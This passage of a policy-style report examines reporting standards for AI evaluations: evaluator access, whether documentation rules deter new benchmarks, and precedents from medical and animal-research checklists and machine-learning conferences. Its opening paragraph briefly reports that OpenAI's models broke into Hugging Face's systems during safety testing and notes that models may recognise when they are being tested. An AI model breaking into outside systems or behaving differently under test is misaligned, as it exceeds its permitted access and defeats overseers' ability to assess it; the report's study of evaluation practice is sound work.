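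Apollo Research also makes arguments unrelated to the length of the window. A model can do harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and outsiders can't inspect these through an endpoint. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing, because the problem arose much earlier in development, so shorter forms would not have helped either.

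The argument is weaker for academic groups. Groups that test open models on their own machines have full access and no deadline. They are limited by computing power and staff time, so documentation may take a larger share of their effort than it does at METR or Apollo. Complaints from testers of unreleased models are weak evidence about academic groups, and only one of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees worked even partly in academia.

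Companies have begun to offer more access. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not named a partner or set terms. OpenAI signed its four assessors two months later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. The EU's AI Office is interested too, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts on embedded evaluations to a further workshop. So far the access has gone mostly to established organisations, which does little for small university groups.

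Better access can also make public reports less complete. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions, but readers may be unable to repeat the work. When they can't, a careful account of the method matters more. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the results of such access are useful.

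Many people who want more access also want fuller reporting. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which has over 100 signatories, calls on embedded evaluators to be open about their methods and findings, the kind of access they had and the broader terms of the evaluation. It also calls on companies to help evaluators do this and to let them disclose disagreements with one another or with the company's staff.

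Facts about access are among the easiest to record: how many days the evaluator had, how many requests the company allowed, whether other testers shared the endpoint and whether the company reviewed the text before publication. With these, readers could tell a thorough test that found nothing from one that ran out of time. Requiring these facts in every report would also help evaluators who need to stay on good terms with a company, since they could say they had two days without appearing to complain.

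## Counts and costs of new benchmarks: do standards slow their creation?

Reporting standards could affect which tests exist and how quickly evaluators run them. People who build a benchmark usually have to describe it, license it and explain where its data came from before anyone else has used it.

The deterrence argument, that this work slows the creation of benchmarks, has four premises:

1. A standard adds work to every release, however small the benchmark is.
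2. The work is large enough, compared with the other costs, to make some people give up.
3. Small groups give up more often, because they spread the set-up work over fewer releases.
4. The benchmarks that never appear would have been worth having.

The reuse argument starts from the same forms and reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. A common description makes a benchmark easier to find and load.
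2. People who find a suitable benchmark use or extend it and don't build their own.
3. They spend the time they save on tests that nobody has built yet.
4. Makers get more credit because more people use their work.

Batzner and colleagues tell benchmark makers that registering with Every Eval Ever will make their work more visible, but they don't measure the effect.

Even a fall in the number of new benchmarks wouldn't show which of the two arguments is right, because the missing benchmarks could be original tests whose makers gave up, or near-copies that nobody needed once the originals were easy to find.

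### The available counts

In May 2026 the Every Eval Ever collection covered 2,273 benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found only 190 in 61 reports that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the collection includes many leaderboards that developers never report on, but they suggest that most benchmarks get little attention from the companies that build the best-known models.

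Neither figure shows how many benchmarks appear each year or how many come from small groups. Both figures also exclude tests that companies keep private. Cisco, for example, told Axios in July that it had built an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them.

### The Croissant rule at NeurIPS

The closest thing to a natural experiment took place at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS has had a separate track for dataset and benchmark papers since 2021, and in 2025 the track began to require a Croissant file with every dataset. Croissant is a machine-readable format that describes a dataset's contents, who may use it and how software can load it. It documents the questions in a benchmark but not later evaluation runs.

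Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) wrote in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that the track had encouraged Croissant files in 2024, but the tools were new and many authors found the process "burdensome". By 2025 Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Dataverse could all generate the file automatically. Authors who hosted their data elsewhere had to make the file themselves, and NeurIPS warned that it might reject a paper without review if the file was invalid.

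| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant file | Not yet part of the rules | Encouraged | Required |
| Submissions to the track | 987 | 1,820 | 1,995 |
| Growth on the year before | | 84% | 10% |
| Accepted by the track | 322 (33%) | 460 (25%) | |
| Submissions to the main conference | About 12,300 | 15,671 | 21,575 |
| Growth on the year before | | 27% | 38% |

The submission counts come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) and the conference's fact sheets for 2024 and 2025. The 2023 figure for the main conference is calculated from a statement that 502 papers were 3.77 percent of all submissions that year.

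The track's growth slowed sharply in the year the rule took effect, while the main conference grew faster than before. If the track had kept pace with the main conference, it would have received about 2,500 submissions, roughly 500 more than it did. This shortfall is consistent with the rule deterring submissions, but there are several other explanations.

The track had been roughly doubling every year, which could not have lasted much longer, and its chairs took the smaller increase as a sign that it was stabilising. The two tracks had also grown at very different rates before the rule, so the main conference is a poor guide to how the track would have grown without it. In the same year, NeurIPS aligned the track's submission requirements with the main conference's, required authors to submit code, changed the scoring system and supervised reviewers more closely. Any of these changes could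 have discouraged submissions, as could the track's acceptance rate, which had already fallen from 33 to 25 percent in 2024.

Some papers may also have moved between tracks. The 2024 rules let authors submit datasets and benchmarks to the main conference, and the chairs say that benchmark and evaluation papers often don't fit clearly into one track. A paper that switched would lower one track's count and raise the other's, even though nobody had abandoned a benchmark.

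Acceptance counts don't help much in judging whether the track's data-hosting rules deterred people. Neither of NeurIPS's two posts about the 2025 round gives the number of accepted papers, and that number would probably depend mostly on how many people submitted, since the track's acceptance rate had closely followed the main conference's the year before. It would be fairer to compare dataset papers with environment papers within the track, because NeurIPS's *DatasetsBenchmarks FAQ* lists an exemption from the rules for benchmarks that consist only of an environment, such as a simulated website for agents. If the rules deterred people, the number of dataset papers should have grown more slowly, but the published totals combine the two kinds.

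After the decisions, NeurIPS surveyed authors about the new rules, and 851 answered. Hosting went smoothly for 82 percent, while 16 percent had difficulties. The common problems were datasets of a terabyte or more, platform limits, and complex datasets for which the automatic generator failed. Authors with unusual or very large datasets therefore seem to have had the most trouble, whatever the size of their group. The 13 percent of accepted papers that used self-hosted or custom solutions also required more work, though *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) has since described a tool that generates the metadata.

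The survey is good evidence that most authors who submitted could cope with the rule, but it provides no evidence about people who saw the rule and didn't submit. It also supports part of the case for standards, since 63 percent of the authors thought the hosting and metadata requirements improved quality, and 69 percent of the 155 reviewers who responded found the automatic metadata reports useful.

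Much of the ease came from automation. In 2025 authors could also fill in Croissant's "Responsible AI" fields, which cover topics such as biases and data collection, but very few did. NeurIPS (2026) made these fields compulsory the following year. Its hosting guidelines list 20 of them, to be completed where relevant, including annotator demographics, the dataset's social impact and a maintenance plan. Hosting platforms generate only the core fields, so the 2026 requirement is a much better test of what happens when people have to write the answers themselves.

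NeurIPS (2026) also renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" that year and widened it to include critiques of existing benchmarks, failed results and user studies. Total submissions could therefore rise in 2026 even if fewer people released new benchmarks.

### How quickly benchmarks stop separating models

A small drop in new benchmarks matters more if the old ones quickly stop being useful. Akhtar and colleagues studied this for 60 text-based benchmarks. They drew candidates from the 190 benchmarks in developers' reports and from widely cited papers, and kept those with clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then searched for more of the underrepresented kinds, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

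They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest score that the benchmark seems to allow. They measure this with an index based on the best score (s₁), the fifth-best score (s₅) and the number of questions (n):

S = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)²√n / [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)])

The index is close to 1 if the top five models are indistinguishable and close to 0 if they clearly differ. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation. The share with high saturation was 42.9 percent for benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5 percent for those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that included the other properties. Benchmarks apparently saturate at different rates, since many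 stop separating the top models within two years while others still separate them after five.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on the formula. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the n in the usual standard error with √n so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate. Suppose the best model scores 90 percent on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 85 percent. The index is 0.79 with √n, which counts as saturated, but 0.01 with n, which means the test still separates the models well. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index with n on their real data, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, though most moved to a neighbouring band and their order changed little. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

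The other consistent predictor was size, and larger tests were less saturated. The formula partly causes this too. With the same scores of 90 and 85 percent, a test with MMLU's 14,000 questions gets an index of 0.26. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but the study doesn't show that models take longer to reach high scores on them.

Some of the 29 benchmarks may not need replacing. The index compares the models with one another and takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it is also high when five models all score 20 percent. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that a better kind of model can make such a benchmark informative again.

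Even on the pessimistic assumption that half of the 60 benchmarks wore out every year, the field would need only 30 new ones a year to keep the same number in use. The NeurIPS track alone accepted 460 papers in 2024, and 84 percent of the papers it accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. Many of these don't test language models, but it would be enough if one paper in 15 introduced a suitable benchmark. The total supply could shrink a good deal before the field ran short, unless the losses were among the rare tests that are hard enough for the newest models.

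Those tests tend to be expensive. Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. Using open-ended answers made no clear difference to saturation. Keeping the test questions private didn't either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit.

### Documentation beside the other costs

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested having its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be cheaper but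 would mean probing other people's systems.

Most benchmarks cost far less than that. The table compares three cases. Only the price of the vulnerabilities comes from a source. The other figures are invented, including the $1,600 for documentation (40 hours at $40 an hour).

| Benchmark | Cost without documentation | Added by documentation |
|---|---|---|
| A student assembles old exam questions in 80 hours | $3,200 | 50% |
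| Experts write and check 400 questions (two hours each at $100 an hour), and two others answer them all for a human baseline (15 minutes each) | $100,000 | 1.6% |
| A company buys ten unpublished vulnerabilities | $500,000 to $1 million | 0.2 to 0.3% |

An extra $1,600 might lead the student to abandon a benchmark, but nobody would abandon the security benchmark over that amount. The argument that standards deter new benchmarks is therefore most plausible for cheap ones, including those from small groups. Forty hours is a high guess, though, for documenting a dataset on a platform that generates most of the file. If the student needed only four hours, documentation would add 5 percent to the benchmark's cost.

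Disclosure can create security risks as well as extra labour. If a security standard called for a sample question, as STREAM does for chemical and biological tests, a sample from EquiStamp's benchmark would reveal a flaw worth up to $100,000 and help attackers until someone fixed it. A standard for such tests would need to let evaluators provide a description of the item, or an old flaw of the same type, instead.

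Running the tests also costs money, and a shorter reporting form would not reduce that cost. Axios reports that security benchmarks are becoming prohibitively expensive to build, partly because larger tests use more computing power.

### Are there too many weak benchmarks?

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. These included wrong answers in the key, ambiguous questions, test questions that also appeared in training data, and unbalanced coverage of languages or groups of people. Since the sample favours widely used benchmarks, people have relied on many of the flawed ones.

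The other 20 aren't necessarily sound, because critics have had less time to examine them. They were 30.9 months old on average, compared with 51.5 for the benchmarks with known problems. The problems also vary in severity. A few mislabelled items among thousands would barely change a score, but Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that many of the often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that reject correct solutions. Anyone who sees models' scores level off on such a benchmark could mistake its errors for the models' limits. Berriche and colleagues found comparable faults in cybersecurity benchmarks, such as the five-token limit on answers.

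Weak benchmarks therefore look like a bigger problem than a general shortage of benchmarks. Even so, deterring people from creating them wouldn't necessarily help, because paperwork puts off people who lack time or staff, and they aren't always the ones who write bad questions. A large company can complete 20 fields for a careless benchmark, while a linguist with a small, excellent test in Kiswahili may decide not to bother. Multilingual tests are one kind that may be scarce, since they made up only 16 of the 60 benchmarks even though Akhtar and colleagues had looked for more.

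Documentation doesn't fix errors in the questions or answers either. A Croissant file can be valid even when a tenth of the dataset's answers are wrong. The automatic checks at NeurIPS found that 11.9 percent of the first submissions lacked licence information and 4.9 percent lacked a description, but someone has to read the items to find a wrong answer. In the survey, 11 percent of reviewers judged the submission from the paper alone, without looking at the dataset.

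A standard could ask makers to report how many items a second person checked and how many errors that person found. Makers could answer "none", but those who wanted a better answer would have to pay for the checking. That checking would probably improve the benchmark more than another paragraph about its social impact would.

Akhtar and colleagues also recommend that makers refresh their questions and decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. The reuse argument is fairly convincing here, because a new team can extend an old test much more easily if the original makers recorded how they wrote and selected the items. Better records of results would also help. Akhtar and colleagues had to choose between leaderboards that ran the same benchmark in different ways, and many were out of date. Their study is a project of the EvalEval Coalition, which promotes shared records, but anyone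 would have had the same difficulty.

### Having NIST run the tests

Another organisation can also take over part of the work. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme in which outside researchers supply test data and NIST does the testing. According to NIST (2026), data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests in the order they arrive. NIST then publishes the scores with the dataset, task, metric and uncertainty.

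According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, a data provider gets measurements of top models without having to "conduct the evaluation" itself. A biology group with good data but no evaluation engineer would therefore avoid the cost of the runs and most of the work of recording them. Every result would also come from one organisation in one format, so nobody would have to reconstruct the settings from several groups' logs. The group would still have to collect the data, define the task and make sure the answers were right.

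The programme is small so far. It started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from one model. It will add only a "very limited number" of tests and models in its initial phase, though NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds. In the early phases NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to integrate, which is reasonable for a new programme but favours conventional tests over the unusual ones that also fit standard forms badly. Developers take part voluntarily, so a company can withhold a model from a test it expects to do poorly on.

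Secrecy is also an obstacle for academics. NIST wants data that nobody outside the programme has seen, so that no developer can train on it, while NeurIPS requires authors to make an accepted dataset public. A university group can't satisfy both with the same questions. It could publish half the questions with a paper and give the other half to NIST, but halving the number of questions would make the standard error of each score about 40 percent larger.

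## Earlier reporting rules in medicine, animal research and machine learning

Most reporting standards for AI evaluations are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Medicine and animal research have had similar rules for much longer, and machine-learning conferences have used checklists since 2019. Studies of these rules give some idea of whether they improve reports, who follows them and whether they drive academics away.

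### A randomised trial of the ARRIVE checklist

An expert group published the ARRIVE guidelines in 2010 to improve papers about experiments on live animals. The guidelines list details to report, such as how researchers housed the animals, assigned them to groups and decided how many to use. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether papers improve when a journal asks for a completed checklist.

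The journal PLOS ONE randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts from March to June 2015 into two groups. It handled one group as usual. In the other, it emailed the authors and asked them to complete the checklist and give the page number for each item. The authors didn't know about the experiment. Trained assessors, who didn't know which papers had come with a checklist, then scored the 672 accepted papers on 38 items.

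No paper in either group met every item. The median paper met 36.8 percent of the relevant items without the request and 39.5 percent with it. The only item that improved significantly was the description of how the animals were kept, which 74.1 percent of papers in the checklist group included, compared with 52.1 percent in the other group. The share that explained the number of animals rose from 3.5 to 7.5 percent, but with 38 comparisons that could easily be chance.

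The request also delayed manuscripts, which took a median of 13 days to reach an academic editor instead of nine, partly because the journal was waiting for authors to reply. Later stages took about as long in both groups, and acceptance rates did not differ significantly. Nobody measured how many hours authors spent on the form. A four-day delay, which hardly matters for an animal study that took a year, matters more for a test of an AI model that may have a successor within weeks.

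The journal never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and it let papers through even if the authors ignored two requests. That probably largely explains why the checklist did so little. Hair and colleagues contrast their result with studies of ten Nature journals, where the checklist was compulsory, editors were closely involved, and reporting improved. Those studies weren't randomised, but Hair and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which checking papers against guidelines during peer review improved them.

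Authors' answers about their compliance are unreliable unless someone checks them. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 papers from 2018, of which 18 stated that they complied with the ARRIVE guidelines. None came close to full compliance, and in the three that included a checklist, the answers didn't match the paper.

Hair and colleagues recommend shorter guidelines with clearer items. Even their trained assessors agreed no better than chance on whether a paper stated the unit of analysis for a statistical test. People who fill in AI evaluation records have similar trouble with unclear fields such as the metric identifier.

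AI evaluators have a large advantage over animal researchers because a harness automatically logs settings such as a model's temperature, and a program can compare the log with the published record. In an animal study, a detail that nobody wrote down, such as the temperature of the animals' room, is probably lost by the time a journal asks for it. The trial is therefore a better guide to fields that a person has to write, such as a benchmark's limitations, than to settings that a converter can copy.

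### Journals that endorse CONSORT

CONSORT, first published in 1996, is a checklist for reporting randomised trials on patients. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane systematic review of 50 evaluations, which together covered 16,604 trials. The main analysis compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that didn't.

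Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1 percent level. One was for allocation concealment, which means hiding the next patient's treatment from the staff who enrol patients. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely as trials in other journals to describe it adequately (99 percent confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

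None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract better-run trials. "Endorsement" could mean as little as a recommendation in the instructions to authors, so the effect of a well-enforced checklist might be larger than it appears. Three of the review's authors also lead the CONSORT group, though they are open about the weaknesses of the evidence.

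The review's search ended in 2010, before anyone could have evaluated that year's new version of CONSORT. A later survey, *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*, found that trials of a type of dietary fibre published from 2010 onwards reported 15 of 36 items significantly better than earlier ones. But the estimates are very imprecise. The odds that a trial described how it generated its random sequence were about 15 times higher in the later trials, with a confidence interval from 2 to 709. The comparison also can't separate the effect of CONSORT from other changes over the same period.

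The observational studies of CONSORT are more encouraging than the randomised trial of ARRIVE. The checklists and fields differ, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about before-and-after figures for AI standards. If reports improve after a leaderboard adopts a schema, some of the improvement may come from better harnesses or from careful evaluators choosing that leaderboard.

### Who obeys a legal duty to report?

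A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials to post their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the main data. The government clarified which trials the law covers in a rule that took effect in 2017. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked all 4,209 trials they could identify with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 63.8 percent of these trials, and had done so on time for 40.9 percent.

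These are the odds ratios for two comparisons, adjusted for other features of the trials:

| Comparison | Results on time | Results at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Industry sponsors against sponsors outside industry and government | 3.08 | 1.62 |
| Quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials against the quarter with the fewest | 11.84 | 17.11 |

If 30 percent of university trials reported results on time, an odds ratio of 3.08 would mean that 57 percent of otherwise similar industry trials did. The number of trials a sponsor runs mattered even more than whether it was a company. This fits the idea that set-up work is hardest for small organisations, since a large sponsor can employ someone who already knows the form. But DeVito and colleagues didn't measure staff or hours, so large sponsors may have complied more for other reasons.

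A lack of resources can't explain all the missing results, since the US government's own trials had the lowest compliance rate, at 31.4 percent. The law allows fines of over $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues found no record that the regulator had ever imposed one. They estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion. Sponsors may have ignored the law because they were unlikely to be fined, and a properly enforced rule might have had a very different effect.

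Academics also publish results without filling in the registry's form. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials at seven universities. The law did not require reporting for every trial. Researchers had published journal articles on 69 percent of the trials, but the registry had summary results for only 46 percent. A paper helps an academic career more than a registry entry does. AI evaluators may have the same reason to write a paper without submitting a record to a shared collection.

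Few universities seem to report many trial results unless they are required to. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 1,468 trials, about 90 percent of those due to report, had no results on the registry in October 2020. According to the tracker the study used, the US reporting law applied to only four of these trials.

The US government has estimated how long the work takes. Its *Burden Statement* for the registry gives these averages for one trial:

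| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Initial registration | 8 hours |
| Eight updates during the trial | 2 hours each |
| First submission of results | 40 hours |
| Two substantial updates to the results | 10 hours (the wording could mean each or both) |

The total is 74 or 84 hours per trial, including the time to read the instructions and gather the data. In 2022, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) estimated the burden for all users of the registry at 1,219,801 hours a year. The estimate has since risen to 1,411,181 hours, according to PRIA's *Government Asks Permission to Keep Doing Its Job* (2025), which summarises a later official notice. That is the work of about 700 people at 2,000 hours a year.

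The hours are a poor guide to AI evaluations. A trial sponsor has to tabulate patients, outcomes and side effects, often from several hospitals, whereas an evaluation harness writes its results to a file. Forty hours is also a small share of the work in a trial that employs several people for years, but it could exceed all the other work on a small benchmark test. The advantage of large organisations is more likely to apply to AI evaluations.

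### Did European rules drive academics out of drug trials?

The EU's Clinical Trials Directive of 2001 is the best-known rule that researchers blame for a loss of academic studies. Before enrolling patients, sponsors needed an ethical review and authorisation from a national authority. They also had to follow standards for making the drug and running the trial, and to report changes and final results to the authorities (Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles, 2006, *The Clinical Trials Directive*). The framework came into force in 2004, and one of its aims was to cut red tape.

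In 2009, *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations* argued that the rules suited the pharmaceutical industry and were bound to reduce non-commercial research. Several local counts are consistent with this. The table's figures for Finland as a whole come from *Clinical research in Finland in 2002 and 2007*, and the others come from *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients*.

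| Studies | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials in Finland without a commercial sponsor | About 90 (2002) | 40 (2010) |
| Academic drug trials before the Helsinki ethics committee for cancer research | 20 (2003) | 5 (2005) |
| Treatment studies under German medicines law by a society for childhood cancer | 33 (2002) | 2 (2017) |
| Clinical registries of the same society | 1 (2002) | 28 (2017) |

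The Helsinki count is suggestive because it covers the years just before and after the new rules, but it is small. The German count covers 15 years, during which funding, treatments and national law could all have changed. The society's researchers also kept collecting data, apparently by moving to registries, which record how patients fare but don't assign them to treatments.

According to *Pan-European Sarcoma Trials*, participants at a meeting on bone and soft-tissue cancers said that researchers were prolonging existing trials to avoid the bureaucracy of starting new ones. They gave the example of a trial that had begun in 1999.

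The dispute is mainly about how widespread the decline was. The EU's proposal for a replacement law put the fall in trial numbers at 25 percent. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials* argues that German statistics don't really support this, since applications fell slightly at one of the two national agencies and rose at the other. But most of the trials were commercial, so academic trials could have become rarer even if the total stayed steady.

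*Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) compared the six EU countries with the most trials. Since 2001, applications had grown by an average of 5.0 percent a year in Italy and 2.5 percent in Spain. Academic trials drove the Italian growth, while the number in the United Kingdom fell sharply. All six were under the same Directive, but each applied it through its own law. National rules and funding therefore seem to have mattered a great deal, and the Directive alone can't have made a decline inevitable.

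EU Regulation 536/2014 was partly a response to the complaints. It replaced separate national applications with a single one through an EU portal, allowed lighter rules for trials that add little risk to normal treatment, and let countries charge non-commercial sponsors lower fees. DIA Global Forum's *Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the regulation took effect only in January 2022 and requires sponsors to publish a plain-language summary of the results. The regulation therefore simplified approval for academics but added to their reporting duties. The counts above end before 2022, so they can't show whether academic trials recovered.

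The Directive barred sponsors from enrolling patients without authorisation. Proposals to license AI evaluators are much closer to this than a metadata schema is, because they would also require approval before work could start. The Directive is a poor comparison for a schema because an evaluator can run a benchmark and leave a field empty.

If a standard covers only formal evaluations, small groups may publish their results as informal blog posts, much as the cancer researchers turned to registries. They may also keep extending an old benchmark because a new one would need more paperwork. These changes can be hard to see in the total number of new benchmarks, so anyone tracking it should count those from academic groups separately.

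### Model cards

The closest precedents within machine learning are voluntary documents and conference checklists. A model card is a short description of a model, usually with sections on its training, uses, limitations and evaluation. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8 percent) had a card, though the paper's main text gives 44.2 percent. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

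Most of the models people used therefore had voluntary documentation, but many of the model cards lacked important sections. A keyword search found a training section in 74.3 percent of cards, a limitations section in 17.4 percent and an evaluation section in 15.4 percent. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 47 percent had an evaluation section. The search may have missed evaluations under unusual headings.

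Only 2.0 percent of the cards covered environmental impact, and software wrote about 85 percent of those sections automatically while building the model. Converters for evaluation logs likewise fill in information that few people would write by hand.

Later studies used smaller samples. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) checked 378 cards by hand and found that, on average, 17.38 percent of the sections had content that matched their heading. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90 percent of 100 cards, but interpretability (how the model arrives at its outputs) in only about 20 percent. The rise from 15.4 to over 90 percent doesn't show that reporting improved that much, because the samples differ and a card can mention a metric without having an evaluation section.

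Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives a rare figure for how long documentation takes. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took 40 minutes on average and had about 600 words, which suggests that a useful description doesn't have to take days. But the employee didn't have to run any tests and was familiar with AI research, so a newcomer might take much longer.

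The experiment also tested whether documentation benefits the model's makers. For 16 of the models, weekly downloads rose by 29.0 percent after the cards appeared, while a comparison group showed no significant change. For the other 26, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, about the same as in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday weakened the effect in the batch of 26, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain the difference well. The evidence is too mixed to conclude that small groups would gain a larger audience by writing cards.

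### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist in 2019, six years before it required Croissant files. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the checklist, a new policy that encouraged authors to share code, and a challenge in which other researchers tried to reproduce papers. It cites an earlier attempt to replicate 255 papers, which succeeded for 85 percent of those whose authors helped and 4 percent of those whose authors didn't respond. Missing information probably caused some of the failures, though authors with sound results may also have been more willing to help.

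Submissions rose from 4,856 in 2018 to 6,743 in 2019, so the new requirements didn't make submissions collapse. The field was growing quickly, though, so they could still have deterred some people. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to 74.4 percent, more likely because of the code policy than the checklist. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that papers improved.

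Authors' checklist answers weren't always reliable. About 40 percent of authors said they had provided code with their submission, and reviewers confirmed this for 71.5 percent of those papers, though some reviewers may have missed the code. 36 percent of authors marked error bars as not applicable, although 87 percent said they had defined the statistics they reported. Only 34 percent of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

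There is some evidence that reporting in language research improved after conferences introduced a similar checklist. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021, and compared accepted papers with a sample of 50 from 2018, before the checklist existed. The later papers reported eight of ten items more often, but those figures came from authors' own answers, while researchers had checked the 2018 papers by hand. Reporting rates barely changed between the four conferences.

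Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without checking, in which case the reviewers seem to have relied on the papers rather than the checklist answers.

The checklist suited some research better than others. It had many items on training models but only one on how authors had collected new data. Of the submissions with new data, 14.1 percent didn't describe how it was collected. In the track on linguistic theory and the psychology of language, authors marked 33.7 percent of items as not applicable, well above the average. A form designed around standard tests could similarly be a poor fit for unusual AI benchmarks.

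Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing checklist answers to make authors more accountable. The EMNLP conference did so in 2025 with a newer checklist that also covers ethics. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. They judged 44.9 percent of the explanations for "no" answers to be poor because the explanations were very short or empty, and found contradictory answers in 6 percent of the checklists. Publication may still have helped, since there is no comparable set of unpublished answers to measure these against. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, but this could produce padding, and a short explanation is sometimes enough.

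NeurIPS now rejects papers without review if they lack a checklist, and it publishes the checklist answers with accepted papers. The template appears in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject. Authors have to justify each answer in one or two sentences, even if the answer is "NA". "NA" can mean either "not applicable" or "not available", an ambiguity that readers of EvalCards also face.

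Checking all these answers by hand would take reviewers a lot of time. In 2024 NeurIPS tested a language-model assistant that compared authors' draft answers with their papers and suggested improvements (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). A similar assistant could compare the written parts of an evaluation record with the paper, but someone would still have to judge whether the explanations made sense.
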